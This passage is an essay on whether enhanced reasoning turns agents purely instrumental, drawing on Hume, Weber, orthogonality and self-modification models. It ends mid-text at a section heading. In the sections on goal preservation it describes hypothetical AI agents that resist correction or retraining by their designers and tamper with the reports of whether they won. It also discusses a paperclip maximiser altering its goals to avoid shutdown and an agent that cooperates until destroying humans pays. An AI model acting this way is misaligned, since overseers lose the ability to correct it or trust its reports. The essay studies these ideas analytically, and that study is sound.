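# Whether cognitive enhancement shifts agents toward purely instrumental rationality

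## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that improves how an agent takes in, stores or reasons with information. The question is whether an agent that becomes much better at reasoning, while its emotional life continues, will come to treat everything except a few goals as a means. Suppose a schoolteacher called Ana wakes one morning able to hold a long argument in her head, find the flaw in it, and foresee the results of a choice several steps further ahead than she could the day before. Her memories are the same, she loves the same people, and bad news still upsets her. Every Sunday she visits her father, who has dementia and forgets the visit within the hour. She also refuses to lie, even when a lie would be convenient. In her case, the question is what she will want in ten years.

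She may want the same things she wants now and be better at getting them. She may have come to care about more people, for better reasons. Or she may have concluded that a hired carer helps her father more than she does, and stopped visiting him.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving information processing, whether inside or outside the head. By cognition they mean perception, attention, understanding, memory, and the use of these to guide behaviour. This broad definition covers schooling, caffeine and computers as well as drugs and brain implants. It also covers the old memory technique of walking through an imagined building and leaving an object in each room. It includes a better memory but excludes narrow skills, such as knowing a list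 of Portuguese verbs.

They also distinguish enhancement from therapy, which repairs an identifiable defect, though they doubt that the distinction matters much in practice. A person with a naturally poor memory may still remember less after taking an enhancer than someone with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory used to be good. The distinction matters even less for a question about goals, because a patient whose treatment changes her thinking or her wants can be as informative as a healthy volunteer, if we account for the illness's other effects.

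The definition does not cover what the agent wants. Ana's case is imaginary, so it can keep changes in cognition separate from changes in motivation, but real interventions can involve both. In their survey, Bostrom and Sandberg mention unlearning phobias and addictions among the possible uses of drugs that act on memory. Someone who lost a fear or a craving this way would also lose a motive.

Emotional continuity means that an agent keeps both its capacity for emotion and its existing attachments when its cognition changes. Someone who falls out of love keeps the capacity but loses the attachment. If Ana at fifty feels as much as she ever did, but about mathematics and a new circle of friends, her capacity for emotion has survived, though her attachment to her father may not have. A claim that an enhanced agent "keeps its emotions" could refer to either the capacity or the attachments.

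The condition applies only to the change itself, which for Ana takes a single night. If it also covered the ten years that follow, the question would be trivial, because she would keep her attachments by stipulation.

### Ends and means

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is something it wants only because it helps to bring about something else. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described what amounts to a test for telling them apart. If he wills an action only as a means to some good, he wrote, then he becomes indifferent to it as soon as he learns that it doesn't produce that good. Suppose a doctor convinces Ana that her visits have no effect on her father's health or mood. If she wanted them only for those effects, the want will go. If she still wants to be there on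 Sunday, the visits were at least partly a final end. (A want can be both.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that a means can cause its end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or be part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Ana's visits to her father are probably the second kind of means, since visiting him is part of being close to him. Describing dinner with a friend as a means to friendship therefore doesn't show that an agent is cold.

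Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's ends. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking and so stops buying cigarettes. Way also notes a much-discussed difficulty, which is that if the means are wicked or crazy, it seems wrong to conclude that the person ought to take them. One common reply is to distinguish what a person ought to do from what would make her intentions and beliefs fit together. A madman who wants a nuclear war and intends to press the button that will start one has intentions that fit together, even though he ought not to press it.

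A person can also make her means and ends fit by giving up the end. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has reason to improve a college's policy but finds that reform requires killing the old don who vetoes every change. She can give up the reform. A better reasoner will more often see what her projects would require her to do or give up, and will drop some of them without any change in what she values for its own sake, so an abandoned plan is weak evidence that her final ends have changed.

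### Three meanings of "purely instrumental"

People use "purely instrumental rationality" to mean the skill of reasoning well towards whatever ends one has, the attitude of valuing acts, rules and other people only as means, or the motive of selfishness. Jon Elster's chapter on Max Weber in Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000) has examples that help distinguish these meanings, though one needs to be extended slightly.

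Elster describes a man in a feuding society whose sister has been insulted. He may track down the offender with great tactical ingenuity, reasoning from ends to means. But he considers the revenge a duty and wants it for its own sake, so he has the skill of instrumental reasoning without a purely instrumental attitude.

Elster's benevolent donor chooses charities according to where the money will do the most good. This makes the donor rational and unselfish, but it doesn't yet show a purely instrumental attitude. Suppose the donor would also break any promise or abandon any friend whenever doing so slightly raised the total good. Promises and friendships would then have no weight of their own for the donor, who would hold the purely instrumental attitude in full while gaining nothing personally from it.

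A weak-willed man may conclude that, all things considered, he ought to do the generous thing, but give in to the temptation to suit himself. He acts both selfishly and irrationally, so selfishness does not require the skill.

This report uses "purely instrumental" to describe an attitude. An agent with this attitude values acts, rules and other people only as means to its goals, though it need not be selfish. If the term instead meant skill at choosing means, the answer would be trivially yes, because greater skill of that kind is close to what enhancement is. Whether that skill brings the attitude with it is an open question.

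### Three predictions

The simplest prediction is that Ana's final ends will stay as they were. It comes from Hume's account of reason and desire. Reason, for Hume, discovers what is true and false, and in practical matters it mostly discovers what causes what. A passion such as anger is not a copy of anything, so it can't be a true or a false copy, and reason has nothing in it to contradict. Reason gets a grip on a passion in only two ways: by showing that its object doesn't exist, or by showing that the chosen means won't work. Hence his line that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and his claim that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no mistake of reason. If he is right, Ana's new powers will correct her beliefs and reshuffle her instrumental ends, and her final ends will be out of their reach. (Some writers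 on artificial intelligence hold a relative of this view, the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final end.)

Hume claims that reason *alone* does not move the will, so the prediction allows for age, boredom or new company to change what Ana wants. Only a change in her ends that came from her reasoning would count against him. Philosophers also dispute his view of rational action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many now read him as doubting that actions can be rational or irrational at all, which would mean he didn't endorse even instrumental rationality. The prediction can still hold under that reading, because it depends on his view of what motivates people, not on his view of what counts as rational.

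Hume also observes that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. So an enhanced person like Ana at fifty might seem coolly calculating to her friends and still be acting out of love.

On a Kantian view, Ana's ends should improve. Immanuel Kant held that rationality includes obedience to the moral law as well as skill with means. A hypothetical imperative tells a person what to do given some end of hers, such as to take the entrance exam if she intends to go to law school. A categorical imperative applies whatever her ends are; the encyclopedia's example is the duty to help someone who is drowning nearby. If such requirements exist and reasoning can find them, a better reasoner should find more of them. But the prediction also assumes that finding them will motivate Ana to act on them. Kant's theory concerns what reason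 requires of an agent, and he allowed that reason may not determine what the agent does, so Ana could follow every step of the argument without changing her ends.

The remaining prediction is that Ana's attachments and principles will give way to calculation. The sociologist Max Weber provides terms for describing this change in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (posthumous English translation, 1947), where he sorts action into four types. Goal-rational action (*zweckrational*) weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. Value-rational action (*wertrational*) follows a conviction about duty, honour, beauty or loyalty for its own sake, regardless of the consequences or whether it succeeds. Affectual action comes from feeling, and traditional action from habit. Ana's refusal to lie is value-rational, while her Sundays are mainly affectual and partly traditional.

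Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, a university course handout, distinguishes the two by the means they allow. Goal-rational action permits any means that works, while value-rational action prescribes some means and forbids others, and correct conduct can itself be the end. In Elster's economic terms, a person with an absolute value has lexicographic preferences, which are ranked the way a dictionary ranks words, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first. Ana would not lie for any quantity of other goods, whereas a thoroughly goal-rational agent would give up anything for enough of something else.

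This suggests how better reasoning might weaken a principle. Weber wrote that from the goal-rational standpoint "absolute values are always irrational", and that the more absolute the value, the more irrational the action, because a person devoted to it pays less attention to consequences. Ana now notices many more consequences. She used to be mostly unaware of the disadvantages of never lying, and now she can estimate them each time she tells the truth. She also thinks of other things she could do with her Sundays. She may feel as much for her father as before but now weigh that feeling against those alternatives.

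Weber did not predict this of clever individuals. He presented his categories as pure types that real conduct only approximates, and he called action with no relation to fundamental values a limiting case. He did think that deliberate, self-interested adaptation to circumstances was replacing unthinking custom, but he described this as one aspect of what he called rationalisation. Elster argues that Weber mostly used that word to mean a change in institutions such as law, bureaucracy and accounting. Stephen Kalberg, in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, finds four types of rationality in Weber's work and complains that commentators have generally narrowed the idea. One passage even points the other way. Weber wrote that people who release an emotion consciously, instead of being overrun by it, are usually on the road to rationalisation in one or both of his two rational senses. Reflection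 could therefore turn Ana's affection for her father into a principle and make it harder to trade away.

### What evidence could bear on the predictions

No one has observed an agent like Ana. Thought experiments about such agents can show what follows from a given set of assumptions about reasoning and desire, and can help identify which assumption the conclusion depends on. Evidence about whether people or machines satisfy that assumption has to come from real cases that partly resemble hers.

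The closest cases are those in which cognition changes, or differs between people, while emotion stays roughly the same. Examples are healthy people who take stimulants to study and people with different scores on intelligence tests. But existing drugs produce tiny changes compared with Ana's, and people with different test scores also differ in schooling, income and much else.

In the reverse pattern, a person's intellect holds up while their emotion or concern for others fails. Such a person can show whether reasoning is enough to sustain attachments after feeling is lost. If it isn't, that is only weak evidence that more reasoning would erode attachments in someone whose feelings are intact. The two cases are easy to confuse because both end in a person who seems to calculate.

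In some patients, a treatment changes what they want while they reason about as well as before. A drug that both sharpens thinking and acts on motivation might therefore change a person's goals through its effect on motivation, and an observer could easily attribute the change to sharper thinking.

### Three games

Much of the human evidence on cooperation, and some of the evidence on language models, comes from simple games played for money or points.

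In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then scores higher by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each member gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

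The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Four players start with 100 points each and decide how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. A contribution of 100 becomes 200 and returns 50 to each player, so the contributor loses 50 points and the group as a whole gains 100. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 200. If nobody contributes, each keeps 100. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player finishes with 250, the best possible result, and the others finish with 150 each.

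In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should therefore accept an offer of 1. Someone who rejects it gives up a point, and the motive could be anger or a principle about fairness. It could also be strategy if the two will play again, since a refusal now might bring a better offer later. Elster similarly observes that revenge may be pure emotion, a duty, or deterrence.

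All three games record what players do with points, but it is hard to infer their final ends from that. A player who keeps everything in the public goods game may be selfish, or may plan to give the winnings to a charity that needs them more than three strangers do. A generous player in a repeated game may be trying to secure the others' cooperation in later rounds. Some players also misread the rules. Someone who thinks that each point she contributes earns her more than a point back will contribute out of greed. If her arithmetic improves, she will stop contributing, even though her final ends haven't changed.

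## An agent offered a change to its own goals

Ana's final ends might shift over ten years without her noticing. It is easier to see how a good reasoner would respond to such a shift if someone offers it openly and the agent can refuse. In the best-known example, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. According to the page *preference stability* on the forum LessWrong, he refuses because he would later want to murder people and would do so, more people would die, and he now regards that as bad.

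This reasoning depends only on Gandhi's present end and a correct forecast, without assuming that murder is irrational or that he values being a peaceful man. It therefore applies equally well to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If someone offers to make it care about something else, it will predict that its altered self would make fewer paperclips, and decline.

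An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from being changed. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals for this reason. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity.

Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill is instrumental, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the pill would lead him to kill one person, and the man offering it would otherwise kill two other people but promises to spare them if Gandhi takes it. Gandhi should take the pill if he cares only about the number of murders, but not if he is value-rational in Weber's terms and refuses to become a killer whatever the consequences.

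### What the two theses predict together

Bostrom's paper combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), better cognition, better technology and more resources.

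Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He illustrates how narrow this definition is with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether it is, because the man could still be a superb planner. He similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan impeccably but lack the ability to grasp them.

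That defence protects the thesis but makes it less useful in Ana's case, because her enhancement improves all of her cognition, including any faculty people have for grasping moral facts. The Kantian prediction that her ends will improve could therefore still be right even if orthogonality is true. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Ana could become brilliant and loving or brilliant and ruthless, and the thesis gives no basis for predicting which.

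Instrumental convergence is part of the answer. An agent will usually want to think better, because better decisions serve its ends. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to, however, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. An agent will also want to keep its final ends while it improves. If it manages both, it will pursue the same ends more effectively. Its subgoals will keep changing as it learns, so its conduct may look very different from outside.

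This argument gives no reason to expect the agent to want fewer things for their own sake. If Ana's final ends include her father's company and never lying, she has reason to protect both. Bostrom does describe an agent that cooperates with humans until destroying them would serve its goal better, but its only final end is to calculate the digits of pi. It never valued people except as means, though an onlooker might conclude that growing intelligence had made it ruthless.

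### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In the model, an agent acts, receives a percept (whatever it observes in response) from its environment, and acts again. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent counts later scores for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so its total is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

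Unusually, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function the agent will have from the next step on. The agent can always keep its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate the agent's power, letting it make any change at any time, so that a guarantee of good behaviour would also cover weaker agents.

Their example is a machine that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates an action's value. This is generally the expected utility of the present step plus γ times the value of everything afterwards. The agents differ in which utility function they apply and which policy they expect to follow later.

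Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and a machine content with everything would play carelessly and earn 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the three agents compare their options as follows.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to choose later moves | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the "everything scores 1" command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future (the result is the same) | 5 | 10 |
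| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it judges each future by the standard it will hold then, and by that standard everything will be perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can score higher for such an agent. The ignorant agent judges by its present standard but assumes it will keep playing the same way however it changes itself, so it sees no difference between the options and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees one decent move followed by careless ones (0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4), scores those moves as chess, and leaves its utility function alone.

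The proof for the realistic agent starts by assuming that the current policy chooses as well, by the original utility function, as the original policy would. If it handed over to a successor that would do worse after some possible percept, the expected total utility would be lower than if it had handed over to the original policy, because every possible percept has some chance of occurring. A policy that chooses optimally would not do that, so the next policy must be as good as the original, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since their definition comes close to requiring it. The useful finding is that an agent can easily fail to meet that definition.

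An agent's goals are safe, then, if it foresees how a change would affect its later conduct and judges the result by its present ends. Better reasoning might well help it foresee the effects, but wouldn't obviously make it judge them by its present ends. A hedonistic agent already predicts correctly what will happen, so making it cleverer would only help it find the command that changes its goals sooner.

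Realistic agents also have faults. They resist correction by designers who gave them the wrong utility function, and they will try to stop any learning that their designers meant to improve that function. An Ana who worked this way would keep visiting her father, but she would also refuse to hear any argument that she expected to make her care about strangers. People often welcome changes of that sort. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess machine might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won.

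### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires Gandhi's refusal, even though the refusal seems sensible. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. But they argue that an agent who drops a goal is not instrumentally irrational, because there is no moment when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

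In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. This fails her old goal, but she no longer has that goal. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a variant of another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and knows her choice will prevent one.

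Whether the critic is right seems to depend on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday whether or not she still cares by then, pressing the button is a necessary means and skipping it is an error. If she wants to enjoy finishing a job she cares about, she is no worse off if she loses the desire. Gandhi's end is plainly of the first kind, since he objects even to murders that would happen after he stopped objecting. Ronya's taste for cake is more naturally of the second kind. Ana probably has ends of both kinds. She wants her father to have company next year whatever she feels by then, but she would lose nothing if her interest in crosswords lapsed. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies to her concern for her father but not to her interest in crosswords.

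Southan also says in the discussion that the paper has a narrow target. An agent might keep its goals for other reasons, such as caring about a particular outcome, as Gandhi does. But that is an assumption about the agent, and the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to apply even to minds unlike any we know. Sharadin (2024) makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument Bostrom gives depends on an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that two leading accounts don't support the more alarming conclusions people draw from Bostrom's argument.

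### Small errors and small offers

The realistic agent in the theorem never makes a mistake. According to the *preference stability* page, less advanced agents may want to keep their preferences but be unable to tell which changes to themselves would preserve them. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out how much this can matter.

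They consider an agent whose choice, judged from the start, falls short of the best available by at most a small amount, ε. If the agent can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). Because of discounting, a loss at step t counts at step 1 for only γ^(t−1) times what it counts for at step t, so an error that looks negligible from the start can be disastrous when it occurs.

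With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum, the agent could be losing everything by step 45. An equally fallible agent that can't modify itself never falls more than 0.1 short. Making the self-modifying agent ten times more accurate delays the possible total loss by only 22 steps. Making it more patient helps much more. With γ at 0.99 and ε still 1% of the maximum, total loss becomes possible only at step 460.

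Other imperfections don't compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that optimises perfectly, but has a slightly wrong utility function or picture of the world, loses a limited amount that doesn't grow with time. This is because it won't change itself in ways it judges to be worse, and its judgment is nearly correct. All of these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so fast. Like Everitt and colleagues, they assume the agent can change itself without limit.

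A series of offers can be arranged so that an agent's goals drift even though it makes no error in any single choice. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because with 99% of his pacifism he is still no danger to anyone, and the money could save lives. Perhaps he would be willing to go down to 95% and no further. But by the time he is offered a sixth pill, he is already at 95%, minds a little less, and is willing to go down to 90%. If each Gandhi will accept a further 5% drop, the series ends in a massacre that the original Gandhi would have wanted above all to prevent.

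Suppose an agent is offered 100 steps in order, each with a benefit of 30. Step k does harm k, as the original agent judges it, and each step taken removes 1% of the agent's original concern for harm. When the agent reaches step k, it has (101 − k)% of that concern left, so it perceives a harm of k(101 − k)/100. This is 9.1 at step 10, peaks at 25.5 at steps 50 and 51, and falls to 1 at step 100. Because the perceived harm never reaches 30, an agent that considers each offer separately accepts all 100. The original agent would have refused the whole series as a package, because the total harm is 5,050 and the total benefit is only 3,000.

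Now give the agent foresight, and assume that refusing a step ends the offers. At each step it asks what its successors will do if it accepts, and values the results by the concern it has at that moment. It takes 44 steps and stops. At step 45 it still has 56% of its concern, and it would gladly take that step on its own, since the perceived harm is only 25.2. But it can see that the slightly less concerned agent it would become would carry on to step 63. Those 19 steps would pay 570, and it values their harm at about 575. (The later agent would stop after step 63 for the same sort of reason, because whoever took step 64 would go on to the end.)

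| Agent | Steps taken | Payment | Harm by the original agent's lights | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 100 | 3,000 | 5,050 | −2,050 |
| Foresighted, unable to bind itself | 44 | 1,320 | 990 | +330 |
| Foresighted, able to bind itself | 30 | 900 | 465 | +435 |

Foresight prevents the disaster in this example, but the agent still goes further than its original self would have liked. A binding commitment would let the original agent stop after step 30, where the payment only just covers the harm. Alexander's Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander notes that the 95% Gandhi will be eager to draw a new line at 90%. Enhancement could help an agent see the slippery slope earlier, but it could also help the agent find a loophole in its own oath.

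The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply to these offers. In their model, what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody can reward it for changing. Here the agent gets the reward only if it changes. The reward needn't be money. An agent is in the same position as Gandhi with his pills if it wants more intelligence purely as a means and can get it only through upgrades that each slightly weaken one of its attachments.

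### When others reward the change

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final ends. It might have a final end about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard an end if storing it uses more resources than the end's likely influence justifies. The agent would then have fewer final ends, but the discarded ones would rarely have affected its decisions. The situations that could matter most involve other agents, who may treat it better if it wants different things.

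In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser that realises its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat. It then rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off.

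Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably account for most changes of this kind. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. Such changes can help with more than promises. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents were like this, they would get nothing. Blackmailers also have less reason to target an agent that visibly hates giving in. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off.

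Greater intelligence can make an agent's purely instrumental attitude less instrumental. The paperclip maximiser began by valuing promises and people only as means, and good instrumental reasoning led it to start valuing people for their own sake. Bostrom's agent similarly adopts honouring its commitments as a final end so that others will deal with it.

The changes can also turn out badly by the standard of the agent's original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each rewriting itself to care equally about both. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, even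 though it consented to each change. It could have protected itself by joining the alliance only with a rule against later changes that were worse by its original goals. But allies have less reason to trust an agent that can still reject changes because of its old goals.

Suppose many agents with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Any weight an agent gives to its original goals makes it a less attractive ally or a less frightening enemy than it could have been. Miller and colleagues argue that, unless the agents agree to limit the contest, the survivors will have given up nearly all of their original goals and may end up wanting almost the same things. This is the closest the paper comes to the loss of ends that some people fear from enhancement, but the cause is extreme competition among agents that can rewrite themselves.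 People can partly observe one another's ends, but they can't change their own by editing code.

Miller and colleagues treat these cases as exceptions to orthogonality, because how an agent changes its goals depends on how intelligent it is. They distinguish a strong version of the thesis, on which intelligence and goals can vary freely in any environment, from a weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong version. They acknowledge that the cases could instead be described as exceptions to goal preservation. That description seems more natural, since in each story the agent could have kept its first goal and chose not to.

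### When learning dissolves the goal's own terms

All these arguments assume that the agent can still tell what its goal was. The model of Everitt and colleagues guarantees this, because a utility function assigns a score to every possible sequence of actions and percepts, and learning about the world never changes what those sequences are. But people state their goals in concepts such as family, honesty or the will of God, and better understanding can change or destroy a concept. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes may need to translate its goal into the new picture.

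The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) built a larger argument on this in the LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace grants that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind, but denies that a crude goal picked up in training would probably survive in a mind that keeps improving itself. Such a mind would have to keep the everyday idea of a paperclip coherent through repeated revolutions in its physics, and go on treating paperclips as its final end after learning that the goal was an accident. Lumpenspace argues that agents spending effort on this would lose in competition to agents that pursue intelligence and power for their own sake, so that what began as means would become ends.

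Many replies were impatient. Some critics said that lumpenspace was attacking a position nobody held, since people who worry about AI already think it is very hard to keep a goal stable through such changes. Others pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could design, not which would win a competition. The word "strong" added to the confusion. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses it for the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, which differs from both what lumpenspace attacks and what Miller and colleagues mean by the word.

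The most useful exchange was about people. One commenter observed that physics students keep their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, which changes a person's picture of the world about as much as anything does. Another answered that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both seem right, because the goals depend on different things. A monk's wish to do God's will depends on there being a God, whereas a student's love of paintings never depended on a theory of what paint is made of. Hume already allowed for the monk's case, since he held that reason can undo a passion by showing that its object doesn't exist. So a change in fundamental concepts disturbs only the ends whose object turns out to be missing or badly defined, while lumpenspace's argument seems to require that it disturb an agent's ends in general.

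Lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the essay, including reflection that leaves people's parochial goals intact and self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting. Nobody has yet observed a system that rewrites itself as freely as these arguments assume. The claim about competition is also about populations, so even if agents devoted to intelligence tend to win, it doesn't follow that any single agent's ends would shift toward intelligence as it learned.

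Learning can also add ends. A child, for example, can't want to reform the pension system before learning what it is. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Beliefs Are Chosen To Serve Goals*, noted that some goals don't fit into a simple picture of the world, and Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motives.

A concept that turns out to cover several things is harder to deal with than one that turns out to be empty. Suppose Ana comes to believe that "the same person" is not one relation but several, and that only some of them hold between her father today and the man who raised her. She still wants to look after her father. She could take that to mean caring for him as he is now, or she could decide that what she loved was a character that has mostly gone, and honour it in some other way. The argument from Gandhi's pill can't settle which choice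 preserves her goal, because it relies on her judging each future by her present goal, and she no longer knows what that goal amounts to.

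## The fully informed and fully rational version of a person

When someone like Ana isn't sure what she really wants, a standard approach in moral philosophy is to imagine a version of her who knows everything relevant and reasons without mistakes, and ask what that version would want. In a LessWrong essay on these theories, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. They motivate it with the example of a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. He wouldn't want the drink if he knew what was in it.

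Philosophers mostly offer these theories as accounts of what is good for a person. But the fully informed and fully rational person they describe is also a case of cognitive enhancement with no upper limit, so anyone who defends or attacks the theories has to take a view on which desires a person would keep after such enhancement.

### Two tests and a wish to smoke

Richard Brandt proposed a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a real person could at least begin. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it leaves out much of what therapists do. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at suitable moments. Nobody may lecture her, reward her or help her to relax, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence her desires. A desire is rational if it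 would survive this process or be created by it, and irrational if it wouldn't survive.

Brandt's test applies to intrinsic desires, which he defined as those that would persist if the person put their likely consequences out of her mind. These are more or less desires for final ends. Brandt agreed with Hume that only desires move people to act, but he thought that keeping the facts vividly in mind could extinguish a person's final ends as well as change how she pursues them.

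In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper applies the test to a 20-year-old's wish to start smoking. Suppose this is a younger Ana. She knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but that is too far away to worry her much. Under Brandt's test, she pictures that fear in detail whenever a friend offers her a cigarette. Her wish is irrational if it eventually fades, but counts as rational if it survives, however bad smoking is for her.

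Sennett finds Brandt's definition of a rational desire hard to accept, because it makes the desires of some compulsive eaters and alcoholics rational. A man might keep drinking after losing his family, job and friends, even though he understands exactly what drinking has done to his life. Brandt accepted this implication. He said that some desires learned firmly in early life may persist whatever facts a person learns, and that by his definition they are rational.

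Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986), as quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), defines a person's good as what she would want herself to want if she looked at her present situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The better-informed self acts as an adviser, and what the adviser wants for herself would often be useless as advice. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her adviser already knows and has no wish to look it up.

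Suppose Ana starts smoking, and her craving is too deep for any fact to remove. Brandt has to call the craving rational. Railton's adviser might feel the same craving and still want Ana to be free of it, in which case smoking isn't part of Ana's good. The two accounts can disagree because Railton judges a desire by what the adviser thinks of it, rather than by whether it survives exposure to the facts, as Brandt does.

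Vividly picturing facts can also destroy a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. If Ana pictured many times a day what dementia was doing to her father's brain, she might find sitting with him unbearable and stop wanting to visit, though she would have learned nothing that counted against visiting. Sennett complains that Brandt considers how a person does respond to the facts but never how she should, and the difference matters in Ana's case.

 

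An enhanced imagination could make someone lose an attachment in this way, without any argument against it. Piper adds that Brandt's test isn't neutral about values, since it favours thought over emotion and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. This puts desires that depend on not being examined too often at a disadvantage.

### Whether reasoning can lead to new final ends

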